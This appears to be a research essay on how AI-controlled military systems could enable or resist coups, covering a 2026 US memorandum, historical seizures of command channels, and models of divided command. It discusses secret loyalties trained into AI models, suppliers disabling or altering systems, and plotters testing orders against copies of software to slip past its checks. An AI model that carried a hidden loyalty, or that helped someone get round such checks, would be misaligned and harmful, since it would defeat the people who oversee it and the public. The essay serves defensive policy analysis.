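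The memorandum defines the chain of command as the designated succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". On a strict reading, an order to shut a legislature illegally falls outside this definition. But Trump named nobody who could decide during a crisis that an objective was unlawful, and the memorandum creates no right enforceable in court against the government. It requires AI systems to operate lawfully and to be steerable, which it defines as being open to shaping towards "a given set of objectives", without specifying whose objectives those should be.

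Its best-known provision requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of a system the forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agency heads must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year. Trump also told agencies to revise their purchasing within 120 days so they could adopt advanced models from several vendors, which would reduce any one company's leverage.

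In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz assessed the policy for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thought the memorandum settled who controls a deployed system but not who decides what it may lawfully do. He favoured Congress for that role over the AI company, the executive branch and the courts. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than the White House admitted, and approved of making commanders accountable. But he warned that accountability works only if the people who enforce it respect institutional checks, and he doubted that this administration did. EPIC, a privacy group, went further in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails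 on AI* (2026), writing that the document "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

Horowitz warns about the situation in which a self-coup takes place. A policy that puts all responsibility in the chain of command protects well against a disobedient colonel or an overbearing supplier, but much less against the person at the top of the chain.

### The revision of Directive 3000.09

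Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, so that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, an opinion article from that week, still described the new rules as forthcoming. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published them, though it may have finished a version without releasing it. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies even the existing directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

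The last published version, from January 2023, therefore remains the best guide to the rules. In a letter to Hegseth, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) summarized its procedures as ensuring that weapons work as intended, operate within a limited area, can be shut off and resist manipulation by an adversary. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive doesn't make clear who decides what level of human judgment is appropriate.

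Gallego asked Hegseth six sets of questions about the revision, on subjects such as friendly fire, civilian harm and foreign tampering, but none about whose orders a weapon should refuse. The omission is understandable, because American officers have never staged a coup and accidents are a more immediate danger. Still, neither the White House nor its critics in this exchange asked for a rule to cover the conflict in Forethought's military scenario.

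The revision might also fail to cover the command node if it deals only with drones and missiles. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon accepted this, a central system that directed many weapons would come under the directive's rules even though it carried no explosives.

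### The power to stop a system and the power to direct it

The Anthropic case concerned a supplier's power to stop a system from doing something. Nobody in the reported arguments claimed that Anthropic could order American troops or drones into action. A supplier can stop a system if it hosts the software on its own computers, controls the licence, or has trained the model to refuse certain tasks. To direct a system, the supplier would need a way to send orders that the machines accept, or a hidden loyalty that makes the machines act on its behalf. The military would also need to have connected the software to weapons.

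A supplier's power to shut off its software can still help a coup, if the supplier sides with the plotters and disables software that loyal units rely on. But it can also obstruct a self-coup, because a company that saw a president using its model to plan the arrest of the opposition could cut him off. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reported that under the new policy a company can't withdraw a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns. The policy therefore removes one way a supplier could help a coup, along with one way it could obstruct a self-coup.

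No one should rely on a company's ability to switch off the army as a check on the president. Its executives might misjudge a crisis, give in to threats, or support the president. Few voters would want a company to have that power over their army because it could use it whenever it disapproved of a war.

How well the policy works also depends on how agencies carry it out. A contract can forbid a supplier to disable a system, but it would be unlikely to deter a supplier that was ready to join a coup. To prevent a shutdown, the government would have to run its own copy of the model and control every update. The company could then no longer cut off service, but the copy would still contain anything already trained into the model, whether an open restriction or a hidden loyalty.

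The rule on modification has another weakness. It bars a supplier from changing a system without the government's approval, which in practice comes from the executive branch. If a president wanted the army's software to put his orders above the law, his own officials could approve the change and the supplier could make it without breaking the rule. The memorandum would still separately require systems to operate lawfully, but the same officials would interpret that requirement. So the policy restrains a supplier acting alone much more than a supplier and a president acting together.

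### Obedience and refusal

If a system obeys only the chain of command, an outsider or a rebellious colonel will find it hard to use unless he can steal valid codes. But a president can use it for a self-coup. If a system may refuse unlawful orders, somebody has to define what is lawful. The table compares the two designs with the robots in Forethought's scenario.

| Order | Obeys the chain of command only | Obeys both law and president, with no rule for conflicts | May refuse unlawful orders |
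|---|---|---|---|
| A colonel without authority orders an attack on the palace | Rejects it if authentication works | Rejects it if authentication works | Rejects it if authentication works |
| The president illegally orders the legislature closed | Obeys | Unpredictable | Refuses if it recognizes the order as illegal |
| The president gives a lawful order that looks suspicious | Obeys | Probably obeys | May wrongly refuse |

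The Pentagon's public position is closest to the first design. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that responsibility for using AI lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". One good reason for this position is that whether an order is lawful often depends on facts that a machine can't check. For example, a president who sends troops to surround a parliament may be protecting it from an attack, but if her staff control the information that reaches the system, they can fabricate evidence of one.

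Forethought disagrees and recommends that developers set rules requiring AI systems to follow the law and not to assist with coups. These rules would matter most where machines had replaced soldiers who might have refused to take part.

Wrong refusals are the main practical problem. Suppose an army's systems receive a million orders, of which ten are part of a self-coup. The software refuses nine of those ten, but also refuses one lawful order in a thousand. That makes about 1,009 refusals, more than 99 percent of them mistakes. Commanders would soon demand a way to override the software, and a president planning a self-coup would use the same override.

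A narrower rule works much better. Suppose the software checks only orders to use force against the legislature, the courts or election officials. If a thousand of the million orders are of this kind, including all ten illegal ones, software that wrongly refuses one lawful order in a hundred would make only about ten such mistakes. Nearly half of its nineteen or so refusals would be correct, and commanders could have a person outside the president's control review them all. The numbers are invented, but the advantage is general because genuine orders to send troops against a parliament are rare.

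A legislature could also write a short list of forbidden uses more easily than a general theory of lawfulness, which would partly answer Nguyen's question about who should draw the line. But whoever can edit the list gains power over the army. A supplier or a defence minister who added the wrong entry could make the machines refuse a lawful president while plotters moved against her. The list would need at least as much protection as the codes that authorize an attack.

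### Courts, legislatures and staff

Critics could object that this view is too gloomy because lawful holders of power don't act alone. A president faces judges, legislators and his own staff, and may fear them all more than a colonel would. Automation would weaken all of these checks, some more than others.

Judges would probably keep their independence, but their rulings might be harder to enforce. Judge Lin ruled against the Pentagon on a matter its leaders cared about, so American courts have not always deferred to it on military AI. But her ruling came about six months after the dispute began, and a self-coup may be over in days. Judges also depend on officials to carry out their rulings. An officer who hears on the news that a judge has blocked an operation may stop because he fears prosecution or respects the law, but a machine that accepts instructions only from the chain of command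 would continue unless its designers had built in a way for it to receive court orders.

Legislators have the most influence before a government buys the machines. An automated army still costs money, which Congress provides in the United States. The Senate would also have to confirm the four-star officer whom the Pentagon wants to lead its Autonomous Warfare Command. But accounts differ on whether Congress could stop the command from being created. Vincent reported that a new combatant command requires authorization by statute. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, although the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need new legislation. Once a force is in service, legislators who want to stop its misuse have to meet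 and vote, as South Korea's did in 2024 with soldiers already in their building, and they need someone to respect the vote.

Automation would weaken the check that staff provide more than any other, because it removes the staff. The damage may begin well before all the staff are gone. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The change saves seconds in wartime, but in a self-coup it would let the machines carry out an order unless an officer stopped them. Many officers in past coups have waited to see who would win, and when people have to initiate every action, that waiting also holds up the order.

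Suppose an illegal order has to pass through four people, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of refusing to start the operation. The chance that at least one refuses is 76 percent. If software replaces three of them, that chance falls to 30 percent. If the remaining officer only monitors the operation, and half of those who would have refused to start it would not interrupt it, the chance that the officer stops it is 15 percent.

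Human staff were never a perfect safeguard. A ruler can replace reluctant officers with willing ones, and officers who share his politics may all obey an order they ought to refuse. But he has to find willing officers, and anyone he approaches may reveal the plan. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets on its own and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If that is accurate, an American president attempting a self-coup today would still need many people to carry it out.

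## Do forces obey whoever holds the command channel?

The brittleness argument assumes that recipients carry out any order that reaches them in the proper form. Machines may come to do so, but every army so far has consisted mainly of people. Plotters and mutineers have controlled a headquarters or message system several times, and how people responded to their messages is the closest available test of that assumption.

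The six cases described here probably understate how often soldiers obey whoever holds the command channel, and none involved an automated force. They are famous cases rather than a random sample, and in five of them the attempt failed or ended in a deal, after which investigators and reporters could question the people involved. Successes are easier to overlook. When General Kenan Evren, Turkey's chief of staff, led the coup of 1980, he sent his orders down the usual chain and the army obeyed, so nobody describes his headquarters as captured.

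### Turkey, July 2016

The Turkish plotters took the General Staff headquarters in Ankara, the chief of staff himself and the network that carried his written orders.

General Hulusi Akar, the chief of staff, had some warning, according to the statement he gave prosecutors three days later (Ankara Chief Public Prosecutor's Office, *Record of Statement of the Complainant*, 2016). Between five and six in the evening on July 15, he heard of an intelligence tip that helicopters would fly that night. He ordered military aircraft all over Turkey to land and stay grounded, and sent the commander of the Ankara garrison to an armoured division to keep its tanks inside. Towards nine, a major general on his staff told him that an operation had begun and that brigades were on their way. Akar refused to join, and a group that included his aide tied his hands.

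His guards had little chance to stop this. Anadolu Agency's *Part II of indictment in Akinci jet base coup bid case* reproduces the prosecutors' timeline, in which a bus brought 33 special forces soldiers to the building at 21:20. The General Staff's head of personnel showed them the way and told the guards that it was an exercise.

The plotters then sent orders over MEDAS, the armed forces' system for messages and documents. At 21:53 they sent units instructions for the coup, and at 22:21 they sent a message declaring martial law. Both times appear in the prosecutors' timeline and in the journalist Murat Yetkin's account for Hürriyet Daily News, *The moment the coup attempt started to foil*. Yetkin puts an earlier message on appointments at 21:28, while the prosecutors put it at 21:48. *15 Temmuz Darbe Girişimi Başarılı Olsaydı*, an article in the Turkish magazine Kriter, puts the martial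 law directive at 22:15.

According to the Constitutional Court of Turkey's *Judgment in the Application of Aydın Yavuz and Others* (2017), the directive announced that the armed forces had set up a "Peace at Home Council" within the chain of command. It removed the government and every provincial governor, dissolved parliament, and put the police under martial law commanders, whom the plotters named in an attached list.

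The message also had flaws that an experienced recipient could see. Yetkin explained that officers assumed a message at the highest urgency level, "Thunderbolt", came from the chief of staff or someone acting for him. Brigadier General Mehmet Partigöç, who sent the messages, ran a personnel department and had no authority to use that level after working hours. The signature gave the title of the council's chairman but no name or rank. Kriter reported that Partigöç's name appeared further down, as the officer who had approved the text.

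The plotters' main aim had been to send the declaration with Akar's name on it, the newspaper Yeni Şafak reported. After they flew him to Akıncı air base outside Ankara, a rear admiral asked him to sign the text and read it on television, but he refused.

If Yetkin is right about the rule on urgency levels, the message system did not enforce it, because it delivered messages that their sender had no right to send in that form. People noticed. Some recipients had another reason to look closely, because the messages appointed officers to posts that others already held. A commander who learns from a message that he has been replaced will probably want to call someone to check.

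#### Who obeyed

About 8,000 personnel took part, with 35 aircraft, 37 helicopters and 74 tanks, according to the General Staff's first count, which the Constitutional Court cited. The armed forces had roughly half a million members.

The timing suggests that most of those who moved already belonged to the plot or served under someone who did. *Transcript of Turkey Coup Plotters WhatsApp Group* (@trbrtc and @hasavrat, 2016) reproduces messages that plotters in the Istanbul area exchanged that night. The plotters opened the group at 21:15. By 21:45, eight minutes before the message on unit tasks went out, soldiers had blocked one approach to a Bosphorus bridge and entered the city's disaster coordination centre. The plotters controlled the army's message system but still coordinated the Istanbul operation through a consumer app, presumably because the official system also reached everyone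 who might oppose them.

Orders given face to face worked better than the written ones, at least early on. Staff at the coordination centre and police at one of the bridges followed the plotters' instructions. At 21:29 a plotter reported that an officer could not convince his unit. A colonel went to help, and three minutes later another plotter wrote that the unit had been persuaded. These are the plotters' own reports, and they were too optimistic. One colonel put their strength at 20,000, but that included army units in Thrace, west of Istanbul, that did not come.

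#### Who checked

The Thracian units belonged to the First Army under General Ümit Dündar. He was at home when Istanbul's police chief rang at about 21:40 to ask what soldiers were doing in the streets. Dündar told a parliamentary inquiry that he then set out for the bridge in civilian clothes with a driver and one bodyguard, according to the official minutes, TBMM's *Tutanak Dergisi* (2016). He said he rang four superiors in turn from the car, the last of them Akar, and none answered.

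At about 22:45, Dündar learned at the bridge that parts of five Istanbul units had joined the coup. He then telephoned his two corps commanders in Thrace. The commander of the 5th Corps told him that a "fake order" had arrived. Both he and the commander of the 2nd Corps said they would not carry it out, and Dündar told them to keep their troops in barracks. By Dündar's account, he heard of the order from the 5th Corps commander, although Yetkin credited Dündar with spotting the irregularity first.

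Dündar had good reason to describe his subordinates as loyal, and the government promoted him after the coup, but the plotters' chat supports his account. One colonel wrote that the 5th and 2nd Corps had orders to reinforce Istanbul. Another later complained that the commander of the 2nd Corps would not send his units, although the plotters had told him that the order came from the General Staff. The commander had thousands of troops, and he refused even though the plotters held the real headquarters and sent the order over the real system.

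The Aegean Army's headquarters also refused, telling units not to move without its own orders. Daily Sabah's *FETÖ gendarmeries ordered to fire on people during coup attempt* (2017) reported, citing an indictment, that plotters also seized the headquarters of the gendarmerie, a military police force, and told its regional commands to rise against the government. In Sakarya, east of Istanbul, a plotter wrote that the gendarmes claimed to have no personnel available. He later reported that their regional chief of staff had told them to ignore the plotters' orders.

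The plotters also disobeyed their lawful commanders. Their jets flew despite Akar's order to ground all aircraft, and the pilots of six F-16s ignored a later instruction to return. In the chat, officers told one another not to answer calls from their commanders. The air operations centre at Eskişehir refused Brigadier General Semih Terzi two transport aircraft, but he took off for Ankara without permission, intending to take over the special forces headquarters. The special forces commander telephoned a non-commissioned officer there, Ömer Halisdemir, and ordered him to kill Terzi. Halisdemir did so, and Terzi's men shot him.

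#### What decided the outcome

Esen and Gumuscu (2017), in *Turkey*, attributed the coup's failure mostly to crowds, the media and the opposition parties. The plotters were mostly brigadiers and colonels, and they needed public support to win over officers who had not yet chosen a side. They reportedly called two opposition parties from the chief of staff's office, but the opposition rejected the coup. Local authorities in Istanbul used some 6,000 trucks and earthmovers to block roads and helipads, and at Mamak in Ankara thousands of people kept tanks from leaving their base.

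This explains well why the soldiers already in the streets could not stay there. But if Dündar's times are roughly right, it does not explain the first refusals in Thrace. President Erdoğan called people into the streets only after midnight, and the corps commanders had refused about an hour earlier because of a suspicious message and a telephone call from a superior they knew. *Turkey's Failed Coup* put more weight on the plotters' failure to win over most of the top commanders, whose support the plotters had tried to suggest by sending messages from the General Staff. The two explanations are compatible, since the refusals kept the coup small enough for crowds and police to defeat.

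Yeni Şafak reported that Prime Minister Binali Yıldırım also named Dündar to replace Akar, the chief of staff, after the plotters abducted him. Officers could then obey the chief of staff without obeying anyone in the headquarters.

A high-ranking source told Yetkin that many units might have been deceived, at least at first, if the messages had been in proper form. That is plausible for a battalion that received an ordinary-looking order to guard a bridge, but less so for a corps commander, who would have had to overlook the dissolution of parliament.

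Much of this evidence comes from prosecutors during a severe crackdown, and some of it is doubtful. Akar's aide told a court that his first statement was false and that he had given it under torture, according to *Turkey's coup commission report fails to shed light on July 15*, by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, an advocacy group founded by exiled journalists. The same group's *Turkey's parliament says 2016 coup inquiry produced no legally valid final report* covered parliament's later admission. These problems mostly cast doubt on who planned the coup. The government blames followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, who denied the accusation. The evidence that the orders were sent and that the 2nd Corps refused is stronger, because the plotters wrote about both as they happened.

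### Two emergency plans, in Berlin and Athens

The Turkish plotters wrote a new order. Plotters in Berlin in 1944 and Athens in 1967 instead used plans the army already had on file, so that recipients would recognize the plans and follow them.

Valkyrie was the German plan for using the Replacement Army, which trained recruits and reinforcements inside Germany, to put down unrest such as a rising by forced labourers. General Friedrich Olbricht and other plotters rewrote parts of it so that the same troops would seize government offices and arrest party and SS leaders. The orders looked ordinary enough that when Olbricht issued the first alert too early, on July 15, 1944, he was able to pass it off as an exercise.

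Five days later Claus von Stauffenberg's bomb exploded at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia, and that afternoon the plotters began issuing Valkyrie orders from the army offices in Berlin. General Friedrich Fromm, who commanded the Replacement Army and had the authority to set the plan in motion, telephoned East Prussia, where Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel told him that Hitler was alive. Fromm refused to take part, so the plotters locked him up and sent the orders without him. One order announced Hitler's death under the name of Erwin von Witzleben, a field marshal who had held no command for two years.

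The plotters had meant to cut off Hitler's headquarters, but its lines were working again within hours. They had also given their messages a high secrecy classification, which slowed the teleprinter operators. Meanwhile, Keitel rang the military districts one after another to deny that Hitler was dead. Some district commanders received his denial before the plotters' order, and others received both at almost the same time.

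In Berlin, Major Otto Ernst Remer at first obeyed the plotters and sealed off the government quarter with his guard battalion. He then went to see Joseph Goebbels, who put him on the telephone with Hitler. Remer recognized Hitler's voice, and Hitler ordered him to crush the revolt. In Vienna, officers began arresting party and SS leaders but released them when they learned that Hitler was alive. In Paris, the military governor, who was part of the plot, had his troops arrest more than a thousand SS and security police, then released them the same night. Soldiers obeyed orders sent through the captured channel for a few hours, wherever the plan looked genuine and nobody had yet contradicted it.

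Remer's check, a telephone call with the ruler, would be weaker today than in 1944 because software can imitate a familiar voice well enough to fool many listeners. Plotters could use an imitation to pose as the ruler, and a hesitant officer could use the possibility of one as an excuse to disbelieve the real ruler.

In the Greek coup of 1967, units largely obeyed the orders they received through the command channel. On the night of April 20 to 21, a group of mostly middle-ranking officers sent tanks into Athens, took the defence ministry and communications centres, and arrested leading politicians in their homes. They put into effect Prometheus, a standing plan for securing the country against a communist rising. By most accounts, Lieutenant General Grigorios Spandidakis, the army's chief of staff, went along with the plotters once they had reached him, so the order went out to distant units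 with the authority of his office. By morning the plotters held the country.

Several differences from Berlin could explain this. The Greek plotters had the chief of staff on their side, while Olbricht had his commander only as a prisoner. Nobody contradicted their order as Keitel had contradicted Olbricht's, because the prime minister was under arrest and the king was isolated outside the city. A plan against communists also suited the politics of many Greek officers, some of whom might have obeyed even if they had known who was behind it. And senior generals had been considering a coup of their own, so a commander who received the signal could easily have assumed that it came from them.

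Eight months later, on December 13, King Constantine tried to reverse the coup by flying to northern Greece and calling on the army to follow him. He was the lawful head of state and several senior generals supported him, but lower-ranking junta officers arrested those generals, and he fled to Rome the next day. The army did not obey the generals, although in April it had obeyed an order backed by the chief of staff's authority. By December the junta had placed its own men in the units and controlled the radio and telephones.

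### Moscow, Rostov and Seoul

Holding a famous piece of command equipment can make little difference to a coup. When Soviet plotters isolated Mikhail Gorbachev in Crimea in August 1991, they cut his communications, including the link to the briefcase he would have used to authorize a nuclear strike. Defence minister Dmitry Yazov, one of the plotters, had a second briefcase, and the chief of the general staff had the third. Gorbachev had no control over Soviet nuclear weapons for about three days.

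As far as is publicly known, the plotters sent no orders through this equipment, so nobody tested whether the missile forces would have obeyed. Some later accounts say that the heads of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force had agreed to ignore any launch order from the plotters. The briefcase was useless for the plotters' purpose anyway, because it handled attack warnings and launch permission, and they needed soldiers to clear a crowd from a parliament.

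On June 24, 2023, fighters from Yevgeny Prigozhin's Wagner company, a Russian mercenary force, occupied a more useful headquarters, that of the Southern Military District in Rostov-on-Don, which directed much of the war in Ukraine. Prigozhin filmed himself there with a deputy defence minister and a senior intelligence officer. He demanded the removal of the defence minister and the chief of the general staff, so this was closer to a mutiny than an attempt to replace the president.

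No one has shown that Prigozhin tried to command the regular army from the headquarters. He said its officers were carrying on with their work, and the war continued under the same chain of command as the day before. The force that drove towards Moscow was made up of Wagner's own men. Few regular units joined it and few fought it on the ground, though Wagner shot down several military aircraft. By evening Prigozhin had accepted a deal and turned back. Occupying the headquarters gave him publicity and perhaps some protection, since the government could not easily bomb its own war staff.

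In South Korea, unlike in Rostov, the man who gave the orders was authorized to use the command channel. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on December 3, 2024, and a decree banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly. The orders came down through the defence minister and the generals, so any authentication system would have accepted them.

South Korean troops obeyed the martial law order, but slowly. Special forces helicopters needed clearance to enter restricted airspace over central Seoul, and the officers controlling it reportedly withheld permission for about forty minutes because nobody would tell them what the flight was for. The helicopters landed at the National Assembly shortly before midnight. Soldiers broke windows to get in, while staff piled up furniture to block them and members climbed fences to reach the chamber. At about one in the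 morning, all 190 members present voted to end martial law, and the soldiers began to leave.

The forty minutes may have mattered a good deal, because the vote needed 151 of the 300 members and troops who arrived before that many were inside might have kept the rest out. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to get the members out of the chamber, which Yoon denied. A colonel from the Capital Defense Command testified that he had told reinforcements not to cross a bridge near the Assembly. None of these officers openly rebelled, but they asked what an order was for or carried it out slowly, while they watched the rest of the country react on television.

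### When people obey a captured channel

The Greek officers received an order that looked routine and came from a credible sender. Hardly any rival orders reached them, and they had little time to check. The table compares the four cases in which orders went out to large numbers of troops.

| Case | Looked routine | Credible sender | Rival channel | Time to check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
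| Athens, 1967 | Yes | Yes | Almost none | Little | Most units complied |
| Berlin, 1944 | At first | Partly | Calls from Hitler's headquarters | Some hours | Some units complied, then stopped |
| Seoul, 2024 | No | Yes, the president | Television, parliament | Some | Troops went, slowly |
| Turkey, 2016 | No | No | Telephones, then television | Some | Few units beyond the plot |

These four cases cannot show which condition matters most, since Athens had all of them and Turkey had none. Seoul is the most informative because the sender was genuine but almost every other condition was unfavorable. Soldiers went to the building on his authority but did not complete their mission. The cases also differ in ways the table leaves out, such as what the officers thought of the government they were asked to overthrow.

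Human armies do not reliably obey whoever holds the command channel, since plotters who controlled one did much better when the recipients had no particular reason to doubt it. But in Berlin and Athens forces did obey for a few hours, which may be long enough for a coup to succeed. Replacing the recipients with machines would change each of the four conditions, and whether that helps or hinders plotters depends mostly on how the machines are designed.

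#### Orders that look routine

People judge whether an order is routine by comparing it with others they have seen. A drone cannot recognize unusual activity unless someone designs it to, and an order to circle a parliament can have exactly the same format as an order to circle a training range. A machine that checks only the format and the code would treat every correctly written order as routine, so the condition that an order must look routine would nearly always be met.

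Automation would also make stored plans more dangerous. When Olbricht issued Valkyrie, officers in each district had to read the order, look up what it required and brief their units, and any of them could stop to call Berlin. A contingency plan in software could start in every district on a single command. With an automated Prometheus, the plotters in Athens would have needed only that command, rather than officers who would open a file and believe it.

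Designers can reverse this by extending the narrow check described earlier, on orders to use force against the legislature or the courts, to cover broadcasting stations and stored plans. The Turkish directive would have failed this check on its first page, but Olbricht's early alert, which looked like an exercise, might have passed.

#### A credible sender

Software is better than people at enforcing the check that Partigöç failed. A rule that personnel officers may not send messages at the highest urgency after hours takes a line or two of code, and a machine would apply it equally strictly to every message at any hour. Plotters who had seized a building but lacked the right credentials could not command machines that enforced such rules.

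Plotters who did have the credentials would do better with machines than with people. The Turkish plotters needed Akar to sign willingly, because officers would have read his signature as consent, and he could defeat the plot by refusing. If the army had consisted of machines that checked only for a key on a card in his pocket, the plotters could have taken the card. An army could require something harder to take, such as a second person's approval, but a president in Yoon's position would already have genuine credentials and might appoint the second person.

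People also differ from one another, which makes them hard to deceive all at once. Suppose plotters send a false order to twenty commanders, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of questioning it. The chance that at least one questions it is 88 percent, and one doubter with a telephone may be enough to warn the rest. If twenty machines all run the same check, and that check has a 10 percent chance of catching the order, they will all catch it or all miss it, so the chance of a warning is only 10 percent.

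If the software had a better check that caught 95 percent of false orders, the machines would outperform the twenty commanders without needing to warn one another. But a plotter with access to the software could find out what it checks and test his order on a copy beforehand, which the Turkish plotters could not do with the commander of the 2nd Corps.

#### No rival channel

In both Turkey and Berlin, people who doubted an order telephoned someone they trusted. When calls went through switchboards, plotters could hope to cut most of them. The Turkish plotters made little progress in stopping mobile calls. They never caught Dündar, though one of them called for his immediate capture at 22:09 and they had a helicopter waiting to take him away.

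If every link to an unmanned vehicle runs through one command system, whoever controls that system shuts out every rival. Automation would strengthen this condition more than any other. With present designs, people can compensate only because they still supervise the machines and can phone each other.

Designers could add a second link that lets other officials halt the machines. It would need different equipment and codes from the first, or a plotter who seized one would have both. Plotters could also use the second link themselves, to halt machines defending the government. A rival channel protects whoever controls it. One saved Hitler in Berlin, and in Greece the junta's control of communications helped it stop the king.

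#### No time to check

Human armies are slow to start, which gives somebody time to find out that an order is false. Suppose that a countermand takes thirty minutes on average to go out, and that the chance of one in any given minute stays constant. If a unit needs an hour to get its vehicles out of the gate, the chance that the countermand arrives first is 1 − e⁻², or about 86 percent. For drones that leave within a minute, the chance is about 3 percent.

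A machine can run its own checks in that minute, so the lost time matters only for checks that depend on people. Every check that mattered in these six cases depended on people. Dündar had to drive to a bridge, Remer had to visit Goebbels, and the officers in Seoul had to ask what a flight was for and wait for an answer.

An army could restore the delay by having its machines hold certain orders for a fixed period while the system notifies several people who can cancel them. An hour's hold would return the chance of a countermand in the example to 86 percent, provided the plotters have not locked up the people notified. Commanders would not accept a hold at the front, where seconds count, but they might accept one for orders against their own capital. A government facing a real attack on its parliament would then have to wait an hour for its drones, and a plotter would try to disguise his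 order as one from the front.

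## How much falls with one node, and can control be divided?

A plotter who took over a command system would gain only the forces connected to it, even if machines obeyed every correctly coded order. The number of connected forces depends partly on the software, since forces with separate commanders may share it.

### What separate forces have in common

A country's army, coast guard and presidential guard might answer to three different ministers but all buy the same control software for their unmanned vehicles because it is the best on the market. The three forces would then share a vulnerability. They might also share the office that issues their codes, the server that sends out updates, or the AI model that plans their routes.

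Systems that run different software can still fail together if they exchange data. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who once led Project Maven, warned in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that errors from a flawed or manipulated AI model could spread through connected systems, especially if too few people supervised them. He was writing about nuclear weapons, but conventional forces have the same problem. If the army's planning software relies on the coast guard's map, a plotter who adds a fake invasion fleet to that map can send the army's drones to the wrong end of the country without tampering with the army's own system.

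Buying military robots from several companies removes only part of the danger. Forethought pointed out that rival makers might all design their robots with AI from a single project, whose flaws or secret loyalties could end up in every maker's products. A secret loyalty would be worse than an accidental flaw, because whoever planted it would know about it from the start, while attackers would have to find a flaw before the defenders did.

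### Ten forces and one flaw

Suppose a country has ten forces of equal strength, and plotters have a one in ten chance of capturing the system that runs any one of them. If one system runs all ten, the plotters capture all ten forces with probability 0.1 and none with probability 0.9. If the ten systems are independent, the probability of capturing exactly *k* forces is C(10, *k*) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* forces out of ten. Adding up the cases gives these results.

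| Forces the plotters need | One shared system | Ten independent systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| 2 or more | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| 3 or more | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 4 or more | 0.1 | 0.013 |
| 6 or more | 0.1 | 0.00015 |

The plotters capture one of the ten forces on average under either arrangement. With independent systems, they are much more likely to capture at least one force but will almost never capture most of them. Dividing the systems therefore makes a coup nearly 700 times less likely if it needs six forces, but more than twice as likely if it needs only two.

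Few real systems are fully independent. Suppose each of ten forces still has a one in ten chance of falling on its own, but there is also a one in a hundred chance that plotters can take all ten by exploiting a component they share. The probability of losing six or more is then about 0.01, almost seventy times what it would be if the systems were independent. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared component, so a government that has already paid for ten separate systems should fix that component first.

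Plotters who capture two of the ten forces may still succeed if too few of the other eight resist. Suppose at least three must fight back to stop the coup, and each decides independently. If each has an even chance of resisting, the probability that at least three do so is 86 percent, but it drops to 20 percent if each has a one in five chance. The case for dividing command therefore depends on how likely the uncaptured forces are to fight.

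### Whether the other forces fight

Rulers have long divided their armies, so there is a good deal of evidence about dividing control of human forces. Some of the most detailed comes from De Bruin (2021), who explains in *6+1 Questions* that she used more than 2,200 sources, including government documents and plotters' memoirs, to record the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years. The data cover who supervised each force, how it was staffed and equipped, and where it was deployed, which helped her judge whether it could have resisted the army. Many earlier studies had looked mainly at rulers who divided their forces and survived, which makes it hard to tell whether the division saved them, so she also included rulers who fell.

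De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced their military with separate armed forces. Plotters may find it harder to recruit commanders from all the forces because those commanders rarely meet, and soldiers in the other forces may have their own reasons to resist. De Bruin closely examined sixteen coup attempts, twelve failed and four successful, and concluded that resistance mattered much more than the difficulty of coordinating across forces.

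Soldiers resist partly out of self-interest. A new ruler may well disband a presidential guard or militia that the old ruler built up, because it is a threat. Its members can therefore lose their jobs in a successful coup, even if they have no great love for the old ruler. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's 2020 book, added that military strength was only weakly related to either counterbalancing or coup success, so differences in the strength of armies are unlikely to explain her result.

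Panama under Manuel Noriega, one of the book's cases, resembles the situation in the arithmetic. In October 1989 Major Moisés Giroldi and his men seized the headquarters of the Panamanian Defence Forces and held Noriega there for several hours. Other units came to the capital and retook the building, and Noriega's men executed Giroldi. The plotters had the main command node and the ruler, but they had not captured or persuaded the units that decided the outcome.

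Other statistical studies give less support. Sudduth reported that Jonathan Powell found fewer coup attempts, and fewer successful ones, where paramilitary forces were large relative to the army, but no effect from the number of separate military organizations. Tobias Böhmelt and Ulrich Pilster found no relationship between counterbalancing and coup success, but they found that attempts were least common where the forces were moderately divided. Some of the disagreement probably comes from measurement, since a count of organizations gives a weak border police the same weight as an armoured guard outside the palace. De Bruin's more detailed data are better suited to the question, but the result would be more reliable if other measures produced it too.

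### The danger of creating a rival force

Counterbalancing does not seem to deter coup attempts. De Bruin found no fewer attempts against rulers who used it, and the odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force. Officers may resent losing money and status to a rival force, and may want to act before that force is ready to fight.

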